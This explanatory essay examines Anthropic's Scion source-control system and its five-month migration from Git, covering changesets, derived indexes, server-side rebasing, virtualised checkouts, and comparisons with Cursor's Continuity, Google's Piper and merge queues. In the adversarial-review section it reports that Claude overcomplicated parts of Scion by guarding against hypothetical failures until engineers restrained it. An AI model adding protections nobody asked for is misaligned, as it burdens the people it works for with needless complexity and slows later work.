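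Google's ABFS (Another Build File Service) shortens checkout and build times in large Git repositories, according to InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources ABFS to Accelerate Development in Large Git Repositories* (2026). Google first made ABFS for building Android and is extending it to the Chromium browser project and to Bazel, a build tool.

GitHub can hardly leave Git, since its customers store Git repositories there. In October, Celenza (2026) warned in *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* that writes were accelerating and could strain systems on which all repositories depend. A month later, in *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*, Raman and Celenza (2026) described new storage meant to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once. That addresses a different part of the load from the one in Anthropic's figures, since pushes are writes and Anthropic's 25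 million checkouts are reads.

None of this was much use to Anthropic when it had to decide, because it was published after work had begun. Anthropic had done five months of work by 13 October, so it must have started by about mid-May. Uber published its account in July, GitHub described its new storage in November, and InfoQ reported the release of ABFS in December. Anthropic could still have built something similar, keeping Git's commands and replacing the software behind them. That might have been easier for its staff to adopt.

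The best argument for leaving Git altogether is that the repairs had already removed most of what makes it distinctive. A shallow clone lacks old history, a sparse checkout lacks some files, and a clone with a promisor remote may fail without a network connection. A company that uses all three already depends on central servers, but it still has to maintain hundreds of complete copies in a format designed for people working offline. Newman quotes Anthropic as saying that the properties that make Git good for offline work were "actively undermining our ability to scale".

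## How Scion stores, merges and delivers code

Anthropic began by asking what source control would look like if its designers assumed from the start that "agents are always online", a phrase Newman quotes. A machine that can always reach a server needs only the files it is working on, rather than Git's full local copy of the repository, and the server can do everything else.

According to TechSpot, Scion divides the work between a server and a client. The server makes commits, merges and rebases (a rebase moves a change onto a newer version of the code) and looks up a file's history. The client, the program on a developer's or agent's machine, tracks local edits, manages the files there and keeps a limited cache of repository data. The cache doesn't hold enough of the repository for the client to commit or merge alone.

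### One edited file

Suppose Claude corrects an error message in a file called messages.py, which is five folders down, in services/billing/api/errors/text. The change goes through Scion roughly as follows:

1. The client records that messages.py now differs from the version it fetched. Nothing has left the machine yet.
2. Claude commits. The new contents of the file go to blob storage in compressed form, under an address computed from the contents themselves.
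3. The server creates a changeset, Scion's unit of change. It holds most of what a Git commit holds, such as the author, the message and the parent version. It also has a list of the files that changed, with the blob storage address of each.
4. The server adds the changeset to the end of a write-ahead log.

A write-ahead log is a record that only grows. Databases have long used these logs to survive crashes. A database writes each change to the log before it updates anything else, and after a crash it can replay the log to recover its earlier state. In Scion, the log is the history of the code, and the server can recompute almost everything else from the log and the stored file contents.

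Anthropic describes Scion's changesets as "available everywhere, instantly", in a passage reproduced in *More on Anthropic’s Scion ripping off Mononoke* (2026) by the engineer Rain Paharia, who blogs as sunshowers. Paharia helped build Mononoke, Meta's version control server, which Scion closely resembles. A new Git commit exists only on its author's machine until she pushes it, but with Scion, one agent can commit half-finished work and another agent, on a different machine, can pick it up without anyone pushing or fetching a branch.

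Newman notes that Anthropic's post repeatedly mentions Spanner, a Google database service that spreads data over many servers but gives all users one consistent view of it. He guesses that the blob storage is Google's too. The natural way to split the data is by size and how often it changes. Blob storage is cheap and suits file contents, which are large and never change once stored. A database suits small records whose order matters, such as changesets and branch names.

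The name "main" especially needs a database because it moves to a new changeset at every merge. If two merges arrive at the same instant, both may have the same parent. A database transaction accepts one and makes the other retry on top of it. Blob storage and Spanner also handle copying, backup and failed disks. Seven people could hardly have built systems that do this as well in five months.

### The same edit in Git

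For a file five folders down, Git writes eight objects and Scion writes two.

| Written at commit | Git | Scion |
|---|---|---|
| File contents | 1 blob | 1 blob |
| Folder listings | 6 trees | none |
| Record of the change | 1 commit | 1 changeset |

Git writes d + 3 objects to record a change to one file d folders down, while Scion writes two at any depth. If each of the 30,401 merges on that day had changed one file five folders down, Git would have created about 243,000 objects and Scion about 61,000.

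Each tree also lists everything in its folder, so a small edit makes Git write many unchanged entries. If the six folders have 200 entries each, Git writes 1,200 entries to change six of them, while the changeset lists only one. Git can save most of that space later by packing objects together and storing many of them as differences from others, but it has to build each full tree first.

This is what TechSpot means by saying that creating a changeset takes resources in proportion to the change rather than to the whole repository. That slightly overstates the contrast with Git, which rewrites only the folders on the path to a changed file. But large repositories tend to have deep and crowded folders, and every commit creates a new tree for the top directory. Git's client also keeps a list of every file in the checkout and scans it for changes, which takes longer the more files there are.

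Scion saves proportionally less on bigger changes. If Claude edits 40 files in that same folder, Git writes 47 objects (40 blobs, six trees and a commit) and Scion writes 41. So changesets save most when changes are small and scattered.

### Derived data

The server needs another source for whatever a changeset leaves out. A file that nobody has edited since March appears in no recent changeset, yet everyone who checks out today's version needs it. Comparing versions is also harder. Git can compare two versions a week apart by skipping every folder that matches. Paharia explains in *Anthropic’s Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke* (2026) that a server with only changesets would have to read every one in between. At 17,000 merges a weekday, a week is 85,000 changesets.

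Anthropic's answer is derived data, which means indexes that the server computes from changesets. One index gives the author of each line, another gives the history of each path (a file's location in the folders), and another has shortcuts through the commit graph, which is the network of changesets and their parents. Scion computes all of them through one general mechanism. If c is a changeset and p₁ to pₖ are its parents, then each type of derived data D follows a rule f such that

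D(c) = f(c, D(p₁), …, D(pₖ))

So the server can compute an index for a new changeset from the changeset and the values it already has for the parents. The first changeset in the repository has no parents, so the server uses that changeset alone.

Take a repository with three changesets. In A, Ana creates prices.txt, with three lines that give the prices of small, medium and large. In B, Ben raises the price of medium. In C, Claude adds a fourth line, for extra large, and creates a second file called notes.txt. The indexes then look like this:

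| Changeset | Files listed | Last changeset to alter each line of prices.txt | History of prices.txt | Shortcuts to ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | prices.txt | A, A, A | A | none |
| B | prices.txt | A, B, A | B, A | one back: A |
| C | prices.txt, notes.txt | A, B, A, C | C, B, A | one back: B; two back: A |

To fill in line authorship for C, the server starts with B's entry (A, B, A) and compares B's and C's versions of prices.txt. The three unchanged lines keep their attributions, and the new line is attributed to C. The server doesn't read A. If someone then asks who last changed the price of medium, the server returns B, and B's record gives the name Ben.

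The history column works the same way, by adding C to the front of B's list. If C hadn't changed prices.txt, both entries would have carried over from B.

The last column is a simple version of what Anthropic calls skip lists. C's shortcut to the changeset two back leads to the same changeset as B's shortcut to the one before it. In a long history, each changeset might have shortcuts to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps back. The server could then go back 30,000 changesets, about a day's merges at the peak, in at most 15 jumps, instead of taking 30,000 steps from parent to parent. The server often needs to search back through the history, for example to find where a branch left the main line, which a shallow Git clone may be unable to do.

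For each type of index, Anthropic can choose to compute values as changesets arrive or wait until someone needs them. Suppose it waits to compute line authorship, and nobody asks for it until after C arrives. The server needs B's value to compute C's, and A's to compute B's, so it starts at A and works forward. This is quick for three changesets, but if 50,000 arrive between requests, the next person to ask could wait a while. Waiting avoids computing values that nobody requests, so it suits indexes that are rarely used. If every checkout needs an index, Anthropic would presumably compute its values as changesets arrive.

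Clients don't depend on how the server stores data, so Anthropic can change an index without updating them. It has added new types of index many times, including ones for detecting copied files and finding files by path. Git's formats are much harder to change because they are stored on millions of disks and every version of Git has to be able to read them.

Meta had already found that this approach scales. According to sunshowers, Mononoke had eight such indexes by 2022, and adding another was relatively easy. To find who wrote a line, Git may have to go through every commit in the repository, whereas Mononoke uses an index to follow only the commits that touched the file. At 17,000 merges a weekday, a repository gains over four million changesets a year, and a busy file might appear in 300 of them.

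Mononoke's server also builds Git-like trees as one of its indexes. Scion must keep some kind of full file listing too, since nobody can check out a version from a list of recent changes. So a good part of the work that Git does at commit time still gets done, but the server can do it afterwards, when no other change is waiting for it to finish. Anthropic's total computation for each changeset is therefore higher than the small amount that the person or agent committing it has to wait for.

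Indexes can also go wrong. Before joining Databricks, typesanitizer worked at Sourcegraph, a code search company, where a copy of the commit graph in a separate database repeatedly caused incidents because it was so hard to update piece by piece. They half-jokingly proposed putting custom indexes next to Git's own storage, which is close to what Scion does. Scion's indexes have an advantage over that copy because the same server writes the changesets and computes the indexes from them. If an index is wrong, Anthropic can discard it and rebuild it from the log, though this might take some time with millions of changesets.

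### Merging and rebasing on the server

When a programmer pushes straight to a shared branch, Git's server refuses the push if anyone else has changed the branch since she last fetched it. She then has to fetch the new commits, rebase her work onto them and push again, hoping to get in before the next person. If this takes her s seconds, and other merges arrive at random at an average of λ a second, her chance of success is

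e^(−λs)

If s is ten seconds and there are 2,500 merges a day, she succeeds about 75% of the time. At 30,000 merges a day, her chance of success is about 3%, so she would need 32 attempts on average. Her chances would be worse during working hours, when most merges happen.

GitHub avoids this for pull requests by merging them on its own servers. Facebook, now Meta, hit the same problem in its version control system and moved rebasing to the server, according to a 2017 talk by Durham Goode that typesanitizer recounts. Anthropic did the same for Scion. The server always has the latest version of the main branch, so it doesn't need to fetch it.

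Changesets make the common case very cheap. Suppose Claude started its correction to messages.py from version X of the main branch, which has since moved on to version Y. The server can find out which files changed between X and Y and compare them with the changeset's list:

- If messages.py isn't among them, the server writes a new changeset with the same list and the same blob address, but with Y as its parent. It doesn't need to open any files.
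- If somebody else has changed messages.py too, the server reads the file as it was in X, as it is in Y and as Claude left it. It combines the two sets of edits and stores the result.
- If both changed the same lines, the change goes back for someone to resolve the conflict (at Anthropic, usually Claude).

In the first case Git would have to write seven new objects, because the commit has a new parent and the top directory has changed since X, as may have every folder below it. Two Git commits always have different top trees, even when they touch unrelated files. Changesets avoid this because they have no part in common when the files they touch are unrelated.

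This is harder than the outline suggests. For example, comparing paths is not enough when one change renames a folder and another adds a file to it. In *More on Anthropic’s Scion ripping off Mononoke*, sunshowers counts server-side rebasing among the hard problems Meta's team had to solve in 2018 to make this kind of design work.

A merge changeset has two parents, first the main branch and then the branch being merged. Its file list covers only what differs from the first parent, which is the few files that the merged branch changed. If Scion listed the differences from the second parent instead, the list would include everything Anthropic had merged since the branch began, perhaps 17,000 changes for a day-old branch.

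### Sparse and virtualised checkouts

Scion offers two ways to avoid downloading a full 25 GB working copy. With a sparse checkout, the client downloads only the directories specified for a job. With a virtualised checkout, it fetches each file when a program reads it. According to Huxiu, the contents stream from a cache in memory.

Git offers both of these in some form, through the sparse checkouts that Anthropic tried earlier and Microsoft's VFS for Git. But Git transfers data in packfiles, which are bundles of compressed objects, and the server often has to assemble one for each request. Scion stores every file separately in compressed form, so it can send the file as it is.

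A test job that reads 2,000 files averaging 10 KB compressed would download 20 MB, less than a thousandth of the full working copy. If all of CI's 25 million daily checkouts were like that, they would need half a petabyte of traffic a day, compared with the 600 petabytes or more in Anthropic's estimate.

However, the job may have to wait for each file. If it reads them one after another and each takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, it spends 100 seconds waiting, and a plain download of a few directories might be quicker. At 5 milliseconds per file, it waits 10 seconds, or less if it reads several files at once. Virtualised checkouts therefore work well only if most files come from somewhere close by.

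InfoQ describes Scion's caches as tiered, which means that a request one cache can't serve goes to the next, and reaches blob storage only if they all fail. Huxiu reports that the hit rate, the share of requests a cache can serve, is above 99% at every level.

If there are two cache levels between a job and blob storage, and each has a hit rate of exactly 99%, one request in 10,000 reaches blob storage. In the example above, 25 million jobs reading 2,000 files each would make 50 billion requests a day, or nearly 580,000 a second, and about 58 a second would reach blob storage.

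Hit rates that high are plausible because nearly all the jobs need the same files. A merge changes only a handful of files. An unchanged file keeps its address, so a copy that a cache fetched for yesterday's version of the code also works for today's.

A cached file also can't go out of date, because different contents would have a different address. Each of Anthropic's Git mirrors had to receive every merge, but a cache needs no update when a change merges. It fetches the new contents only when someone first requests them. The only information that has to be current is which changeset is the latest on the main branch, and that takes a few bytes.

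Virtualised checkouts work poorly for programs that read every file. An agent that searches the repository for a phrase by opening each file would download all 25 GB, one file at a time. It should send the search to a server instead, which is presumably one reason Anthropic built code search and the index of paths alongside Scion. An agent can also find out from the server who last changed a line, or how two versions differ, without downloading the files.

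### What Anthropic gave up

Without a network connection, an engineer can still edit the files on her laptop, because Scion's client tracks edits locally. But she can't commit, compare old versions or find out who wrote a line. If she has a virtualised checkout, she also can't open files she hasn't opened before.

In the reply Willison quotes, the Scion engineer argues from priorities: Claude is the heaviest user, and it is always online. The reply doesn't address whether Anthropic could add some offline support later. The lack of it also affects the people who still direct and review Claude's work, but an engineer who writes nearly all her code through Claude can't do much on that train anyway, whatever version control system she has. The loss is greatest for engineers who still type code by hand, and Anthropic has few of them left.

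A more serious drawback is that everyone depends on the same servers. If Scion goes down, nobody at Anthropic can commit. On a day with 17,000 merges, an hour's outage would delay about 700 of them on average and stop about a million CI checkouts. With Git, anyone who has a clone can keep working during an outage, and a few of several hundred mirrors can fail without much harm.

In practice, Anthropic had already lost much of that protection, because its CI machines depended on servers for code even with Git. Scion extends this dependence to developers and agents, who could previously commit without a server. As TechSpot says, server performance and availability now matter more.

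Backups also matter more with Scion than with Git. A company that loses its Git server can recover most of its code from the full clones on its employees' laptops, but Scion's clients have only fragments. Anthropic therefore has to protect the log and the blobs extremely well, though it can tolerate losing the indexes and caches.

Willison's comparison with Subversion is right about where the history is stored, and both systems require a connection to commit. In other ways Scion is closer to Git. It addresses content by what it contains, and its changesets form a graph of parents and merges, whereas Subversion numbers its versions in a single sequence and treats a branch as a copy of a directory. Subversion users merge changes on their own machines and then commit the result, while Scion's server does both.

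Game studios have a similar problem for a different reason, since artwork and sound take up far more space than code. Epic Games' *The Lore Version Control System* describes a system whose clients also hold only the data they are using and fetch the rest from a server when they need it. Central servers and fetching on demand are useful when a repository is very large and the connection is reliable, even if no AI agents are involved.

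After dozens of hours studying Mononoke and other systems, typesanitizer thought both the changesets and the unequal roles of client and server were too obvious for Anthropic to need to emphasise. At Databricks, typesanitizer looks after thousands of Git checkouts of a monorepo whose main branch has between 20 and 50 GB of history. Part of the job is building safeguards to stop agents from getting their Git repositories into states that make Git extremely slow. The need for these safeguards is some independent evidence for keeping the client simple, because an agent can't damage a local history that it doesn't have.

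### Cursor's way of keeping Git

Cursor also has a large monorepo and a lot of agents. It decided to keep Git and replace the storage behind it. In *Git at any scale*, Vicent Martí explains the new storage system, called Continuity, and why several more obvious designs had failed.

One of those designs looks a lot like Scion. It stores Git's objects in a large distributed database, which seems natural because Git already identifies every object by its contents. Reading a long history is slow, though, because the objects form a chain, and a program can't request the next object until it has read the previous one. If each request takes 5 milliseconds, reading 30,000 commits and their top trees one after another takes five minutes. Shawn Pearce, an engineer at Google, built such a system, and it was good enough for everyday commands. But Git's protocol still required the server to send packfiles,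 which made cloning so slow that Google dropped the design.

Scion avoids both problems. Its clients don't clone, so the server doesn't need to produce packfiles of the whole history, and the indexes replace most of the long walks with a few lookups.

GitHub took a different approach in about 2013 with a system called Spokes, which keeps several complete copies of each repository on separate machines. Spokes accepts a push only when a majority of the copies have confirmed it. All copies stay in sync, so any of them can serve a reader. But each round of confirmation takes as long as the slowest machine, so adding copies to serve more readers slows down writes. Martí says three copies used to be plenty but are no longer enough for a big company's monorepo, mainly because of CI.

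Continuity removes that trade-off with a write-ahead log, which Cursor keeps in S3, Amazon's blob storage service. When someone pushes, the server uploads the packfile to S3 and then adds a pointer to it in the log's index. The push takes effect only at that second step, which succeeds only if no one else has changed the index in the meantime. Continuity's servers hold ordinary Git repositories, but only as caches. If one is lost, a server rebuilds it from the log.

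Before a server answers a read request, it checks with S3 whether its copy is current, which takes less than 10 milliseconds on average. If the copy is behind, the server updates it before answering. In Cursor's tests with up to 100 copies, read capacity grew in proportion to the number of copies, and pushes didn't slow down. Continuity handled up to 120 pushes a second on standard S3 and over 300 on a faster version of S3.

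Scion and Continuity both treat a log as the true record and everything else as replaceable. In a footnote to *Anthropic’s Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke*, sunshowers writes that Cursor's system has similar insights but many key differences in design. The main difference is what they log. Continuity logs packfiles, so everything that reads from it can still be Git.

A system like Continuity could have handled Anthropic's volume of changes. At 120 pushes a second, it could accept over ten million a day, about 340 times Anthropic's daily record for merges. That leaves plenty of room even if each merged change takes 20 pushes. Continuity would also have solved the problem of mirrors that fall behind, because each copy checks that it is current before answering a request.

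It would have helped much less with the size of the downloads. If 100 copies shared CI's checkouts and served full working copies, each would have had to send more than 70 GB a second. To bring that down, Anthropic would still have needed shallow clones, sparse checkouts and the rest, and would have had the same trouble choosing directories and fetching old versions. It could have added a tool like Microsoft's to fetch files on demand. That might have worked, but Anthropic would have had to build and run a second large system on top of the first.

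Cursor sells this storage through a hosting platform called Origin, so it has good reason to leave its customers' tools alone. Martí points out that a Git host can change its own servers freely but can't change the client without annoying its users. Anthropic could change the client because the only users were its own staff and agents. Changesets, server-side commits and virtualised checkouts all depend on that change.

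## How seven people and Claude built Scion and moved the company to it

Newman divides a project like Scion into four phases: finding out how people use the current system, designing and building the new one, testing it at scale, and then "very, very carefully" moving everyone across without interrupting their work. He thinks each phase would normally take many months at best, but Anthropic completed all four in five months.

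### Which five months?

Anthropic announced the finished migration on 13 October, so the work began by mid-May at the latest. It probably began around April.

The import pipeline, the program that copied the code's history from Git into Scion, probably existed before 7 April 2026. According to TechSpot, an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview rewrote it. Anthropic published that model's *System Card* (2026), a document on its abilities and risks, on 7 April. The rewrite happened before then unless the engineers kept using an early version after the finished one existed.

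The other clue is that merges rose about tenfold during the project. If merges grew steadily between January and late May, Anthropic was merging about 1,600 changes per weekday in early March and about 2,000 in early April. Five months after those dates, it was merging roughly 9,000 in early August and 17,000 in early September. That is less than sixfold growth from a March start and about eightfold from an April start, and only eightfold is close enough to a round "10x". April to September therefore fits both clues best, though Anthropic may be counting the five months from a later date, after some early work on the pipeline.

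If the team started in April, the first changes went through Antique seven or eight weeks later, and Antique had almost entirely replaced pull requests three and a half months after the start. If the team started in mid-May, it had the new review tool in use within about two weeks. Claude might be fast enough for that, but it seems hasty for a tool a whole company depends on.

### Importing the history

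The requirements were probably easier to collect than usual. Newman points out that each team may have its own needs, and at most companies somebody has to ask what they are. At Anthropic, Claude was the heaviest user and most of the load came from CI jobs fetching code, so the team could cover most of the use by getting a few operations right. The team also had an existing design to draw on, because changesets came from Meta's Mononoke, as typesanitizer notes.

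A first version of Scion would have been of little use without the existing code and its history. Git and Scion record changes differently, so the pipeline couldn't just copy files across. In outline, it had to do the following for every commit:

1. Pick a commit whose parents are already in Scion.
2. Compare its top tree with that of its first parent, to find out which files changed.
3. Put the new contents of those files in blob storage, unless the same contents are already there.
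4. Write a changeset with the author, the message, the list of files and the parents' identifiers in Scion.

Meanwhile, people and agents were still merging into Git. If the pipeline imports r commits a day, m new ones arrive each day and B are waiting at the start, it catches up after

B / (r − m)

days. Suppose there are a million old commits and the pipeline handles 20,000 a day. With 3,000 new commits a day, it needs about 59 days. With 17,000 a day, it needs 333, because nearly all of its capacity goes on keeping up with new work.

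The engineers had written the first pipeline by hand, according to Huxiu. The model's version was four times as fast and used about a twentieth of the memory. In the example, a fourfold speed-up cuts 59 days to 13, and 333 days to 16, so it saves much more time when merges are growing quickly. Lower memory use also lets a company run more copies of the program on one machine for work that can be split up, such as compressing and uploading files.

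The task suited a model because the old pipeline already produced correct output, or at least output the engineers could check. Claude could run both versions on the same commits and compare the results, then try one idea after another and keep whatever was faster. Anthropic lists this kind of work, the micro-optimisation of complex programs, among the things Claude can now do autonomously. The fourfold gain is weaker evidence of how Claude compares with a good engineer, because people often write a first version just to get something working. An engineer with a few spare weeks might also have made the pipeline much faster, though probably none of the seven had that much time.

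### Running beside Git and switching over

Anthropic kept merging code throughout the move, so for a time both Git and Scion had to store it. A pipeline from Git to Scion suits a setup where Git is still the official copy and Scion is updated shortly after.

A company can therefore move readers before writers. A CI job that only needs the files of one version can get them from either system. If something goes wrong with Scion, an engineer can point the job back at Git without losing anything. The company can start with one job in a thousand and increase the share as its confidence grows. This also tests Scion under real load, which is Newman's third phase.

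Writers are harder to move because only one system at a time can determine which version of the main branch is the latest. If Git and Scion both accepted merges independently, the company would soon have two different main branches. Control of the main branch therefore has to pass from Git to Scion at a single moment. The quiet week at the end of July would have been a convenient time, although a well-rehearsed switch takes only minutes.

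The users were unusually easy to move to Scion. Most were programs, and changing the setup shared by all CI jobs moves millions of checkouts at once. Agents have no habits to unlearn and can read the instructions for a new command each time they need it. Engineers who write nearly all their code through Claude hardly have to learn the commands either. Scripts that call Git take more work because someone has to find and change each one, but Claude can do most of that.

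The company retired the mirrors last. As readers moved to Scion, the jobs still on Git could share fewer mirrors, so the company could save money before the last user left Git.

### What the seven people did

Seven people working for five months comes to 35 person-months. In that time the team built Scion, Antique and what Anthropic calls "half a dozen related systems", in a passage that Newman quotes. That is about eight systems, at a little over four person-months each, and the total also had to cover the migration. The 35 person-months presumably leave out some help from colleagues, who had to try the new tools and report what broke.

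Huxiu reports that the engineers neither typed code nor checked Claude's line by line, although the same article says they wrote the first import pipeline by hand. By its account, their main job was to understand why Claude wanted to make a change, and the word they said to it most often was "no". This fits Anthropic's description of the company as a whole, where people set the direction and Claude writes most of the code. The engineers also had to judge when Claude was solving a problem that didn't matter, which one of their own methods made more common.

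### Adversarial review

In adversarial review, one AI model tries to find flaws in a design or code that another model, or another session of the same model, produced. For example, Claude might write the part of Scion that moves the main branch to a new changeset. A second session then looks for ways the code could fail. The first session answers each objection, usually by changing the code, and the second reviews the code again.

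This finds many real faults. An ordinary review by the model that wrote the code is weaker, since the model may well accept the same reasoning that led it to the design. Willison uses the method on his own projects and often has Claude and OpenAI's GPT criticise each other's work. Models from two companies are less likely to miss the same faults. That risk is higher in the process Huxiu describes, where Claude reviews Claude.

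Anthropic found the method very effective but also "myopic". In the passage Willison quotes, the company says that Claude overcomplicated parts of Scion because of hypothetical worries, and that experienced engineers had to restrain it. Willison had seen the same thing in his own work.

One objection a reviewer could raise about a system like Scion is that two merges might try to move the main branch at the same instant. At 30,000 merges a day, each taking a twentieth of a second, another merge arrives while one is in progress about 1.7% of the time, or 500 times a day, so the code has to handle it.

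The other objection is that two different files might get the same address in blob storage, so that one replaces the other. If addresses are 256 bits long and n files have effectively random ones, the chance that any two match is about

n² / 2²⁵⁷

For a trillion files, the chance of a clash is around 4 in 10⁵⁴. A reviewer can describe this failure just as convincingly as the other, and it would be worse because the company would lose code without noticing. Claude might respond by adding a second address for every file, a check on every read and a procedure for repairing clashes, all of which would be correct but never useful.

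Protection against a failure is worth adding if the chance of the failure, multiplied by the damage it would do, is greater than the effort of writing and maintaining the protection. A reviewer told to find flaws is good at noticing that a failure is possible, but has much less reason to estimate how likely it is, and none to consider the effort of preventing it. Each addition also gives the reviewer more code to examine in the next round, so it won't necessarily run out of flaws to report.

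Someone therefore has to decide which objections to ignore. They need to know how the company uses the system, how often its machines fail and what an hour's outage would cost. Claude could presumably do more of this if engineers gave it those facts and told it that simplicity matters, but in 2026 Anthropic still needed its engineers to do it. This was probably one of the better uses of the seven-person team's time, because complicated code would have slowed every later change.

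### How much faster and smaller

Anthropic gives three main results, all in a passage that Newman quotes, and they measure quite different things.

The largest difference is that Scion uses 1/200th of the processors and memory that the Git mirrors did. This figure leaves out disk space, network traffic and money, and may also leave out the machines behind the database and blob storage, which belong to whichever company provides those services. Newman writes that Scion outperforms Git by multiple orders of magnitude, but he is comparing it with several hundred copies of Git doing a job Git wasn't designed for. He makes much the same point when he attributes the difference to Scion's tailored design.

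Checkouts for CI and research jobs are now roughly 100 times faster, taking seconds instead of minutes. Some of the waiting may have moved into the jobs' running time, though, since a job with a virtualised checkout waits for its files as it runs. Total job time is a better measure because it includes those waits.

The third result comes closer to measuring that. According to TechSpot, the faster checkouts freed 25% of the processor capacity that CI uses. A machine usually can't do anything else while it waits for code, but the company still pays for it. If a typical job took 12 minutes and spent three of them fetching code, cutting the fetch time to almost nothing would free about a quarter of the machines.

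A saving of a quarter in testing lets the same machines do a third more work. If the load doubles every five and a half weeks, as CI jobs did in the months before mid-September, growth uses up that extra capacity in just over two weeks. At the same rate, the 200-fold reduction in source control lasts about 42 weeks before Scion needs as many processors as the mirrors did, assuming its needs grow in step with the load.

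### Google's four years

Newman called his post a four-year project in five months. Four years is how long Google took to move its monorepo from Perforce, a commercial version control system, to its own system, Piper.

Google's Perforce ran on a single server under a stairwell, according to Graphite, which sells code review tools. By 2011, the server served over 12,000 people and handled 11 to 12 million commands a day. Google had bought some of the best hardware available, but the processors still occasionally reached their limit and connections failed. Eight administrators looked after the server, and a second machine was on standby in case it broke down.

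Engineers had been looking for an alternative since 2008. They decided against splitting up the monorepo and couldn't find a clear way to migrate to Subversion. That left building a new system that would spread the repository over many machines.

Much of the difficulty came from the software that depended on Perforce. When the migration began, 300 tools relied on its API. The team also kept finding live Google services that depended on Perforce, so a mistake could have affected the public. After Oracle sued Google in 2010 for copying the Java API in Android, engineers began to worry about copying Perforce's API. Google had technical writers produce a specification, and engineers who had never seen Perforce's API used it to write a new one.

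Late in the project, Google wrote each commit to both its old system and Piper, and tried Piper in a few regions. Members of the team went to the desks of engineers who hadn't moved yet, some of them very senior, and persuaded them to switch. One Saturday in 2012, the team of ten gathered in a conference room with scripts they had rehearsed. They made source control read-only for a few minutes and moved the last of its state without losing anything.

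Google got no benefit from Piper until that day, which made the project a large gamble. Anthropic could reduce its risk by moving readers first, and it had five months of work at stake, compared with Google's four years.

### How alike the two projects were

The four years seem to include a lot of time spent looking for alternatives. Google's engineers began to consider them in 2008 and finished the move in 2012, which leaves little room for more than four years of building and migrating alone. A like-for-like comparison would have to count Anthropic's time from when its engineers first looked for a way out of their trouble with Git, including the time they spent on mirrors and other repairs.

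Newman also concedes that Google faced greater challenges. In traffic alone, that isn't obvious:

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | Perforce, one main server | Git, several hundred mirrors at the peak |
| Daily load on it | 11 to 12 million commands (2011) | about 25 million CI checkouts (2026) |
| Changes per workday | about 40,000, some years after the move | about 17,000 in early September, with a record of 30,401 |
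| Team | ten at the switch | seven |
| Also built in the same project | no review tool or code search | review tool, code search, access management and more |

The figure of 40,000 changes a day comes from Google's own paper, *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, and 24,000 of those changes were automated. Automated commits only began to rise after Google switched to Piper, so its daily total during that migration was probably well below 40,000. Anthropic may have been merging changes faster than Google was at the same stage.

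Google had far more people and old tools to move. Graphite says that 25,000 engineers had to switch, but that figure may date from a few years after the move, since Google's account gives the same number for about 2015 and Perforce had 12,000 daily users at Google in 2011. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it also had much less time to accumulate forgotten scripts and live services that relied on Git without anyone noticing.

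Salesforce, which sells business software, is another useful comparison because it didn't have to build anything as large as Scion. In 2021, after nearly two decades on Perforce, it decided to move its main codebase to Git. Two years later the move was nearly complete, according to Nyberg's *Explaining Salesforce’s Large-Scale Migration to Git*. Salesforce spent those two years preparing and migrating, so Anthropic's five months were short even for a migration to finished software, although Salesforce's code was much older.

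### Newman's explanations for the speed

One of Newman's explanations is that Anthropic could design for its own needs. This accounts for most of the performance gain. It also saved some work, since the team didn't have to make history available offline or support every kind of project. But Google also designed Piper for one company and made very similar assumptions about its users. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* says that developers have to be online to get the full benefit of Google's tools. Most of them use a system that shows the whole repository but stores only the files they have changed, on average fewer than ten. Since both companies had a tailored design, it can't explain why one took five months and the other four years.

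Newman also points to ready-made storage, which in Scion's case means Spanner and a blob storage service. When Google built Piper on its existing Bigtable database around 2010, it still had to implement Paxos, a method for getting several machines to agree on the order of events even if some stop responding. Paxos is notoriously hard to get right, and Piper's team had to borrow an expert from the Spanner team, which hadn't finished its own implementation. Piper later moved to Spanner itself. Anthropic could rent this kind of storage in 2026, which must have saved months at least.

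Salesforce, however, had a complete version control system ready-made and still needed more than two years. Newman's last explanation, which he emphasises most, is the speed of AI. He thinks current AI is superhumanly fast, though not superhumanly intelligent, so the same engineers can attempt much larger projects.

Faster coding can explain only part of the difference. Suppose a project takes 48 months and AI reduces the time for writing code to zero. The project would then take five months only if writing code had taken up at least 43 of the original 48, or about 90%. Writing code was a much smaller share of Google's project. Finding hidden dependencies, testing in a few regions and persuading 12,000 or more engineers would have taken longer than five months, however fast the code was written.

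AI also speeds up some of this other work. If 300 tools need changing and each takes an engineer a week, the job would take one person nearly six years. Many copies of Claude can change all 300 in parallel, though engineers then have to check the results. The same is true of writing tests or tracing why two systems return different results for the same file. And since Claude was also the main user, Anthropic had fewer people to help through the switch.

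So Newman's headline somewhat overstates AI's contribution. Judging by Salesforce, a larger team without AI might have needed around two years, given the same rented storage and fairly young codebase. That would make Anthropic about five times as fast in calendar time, while Newman's comparison implies nearly ten. The labour saving could be greater, because the seven people also built a review tool and the other systems in those months. Newman expects more companies to build their own software this way, with AI writing the company-specific parts and standard services managing the data.

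## Testing and reviewing tens of thousands of changes a day

Testing each change on its own doesn't show whether changes work together. Suppose Ana renames a function and updates every place that calls it. Meanwhile Ben, working from yesterday's version, adds a call that uses the old name. Both changes pass their tests, and they touch different files, so they merge without a conflict. The program breaks because Ben's line calls a function that no longer exists.

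Many companies prevent this with a merge queue, which tests each approved change against the latest main branch before admitting it. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The queue takes the first change in line and applies it to the latest version of the main branch.
2. CI tests the combination. Nothing else can merge in the meantime, so the result stays valid.
3. If the tests pass, the change merges. If they fail, it goes back to its author.
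4. The queue moves on to the next change.

Ben's change would fail at the second step, and the main branch would stay "green", as developers call a version that passes its tests. (A version that fails is "red".)

### Testing one change at a time

If the tests take ten minutes, this queue merges six changes an hour, or 144 a day. At 30,000 merges a day, it would need about 208 days to merge one day's changes. To keep up, it would have to finish each test in 2.9 seconds, but fetching the code alone takes seconds.

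The tests may also take longer than ten minutes. TechSpot reports that hundreds or thousands of changes can merge at Anthropic while tests are still running, and even at the record rate, 2,000 merges take more than an hour and a half. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't effectively use a merge queue that locks the whole repository while it tests changes.

Much smaller projects run into the same limit. The programmer Steve Yegge runs about forty AI agents around the clock on an online game, and they produce about 175 commits a day. His build takes half an hour, so testing commits one at a time would cover only 48 a day. Julien Danjou describes the case in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*. Danjou runs Mergify, which sells merge queues, and he tells readers to discount his opinion accordingly.

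### Batches and speculation

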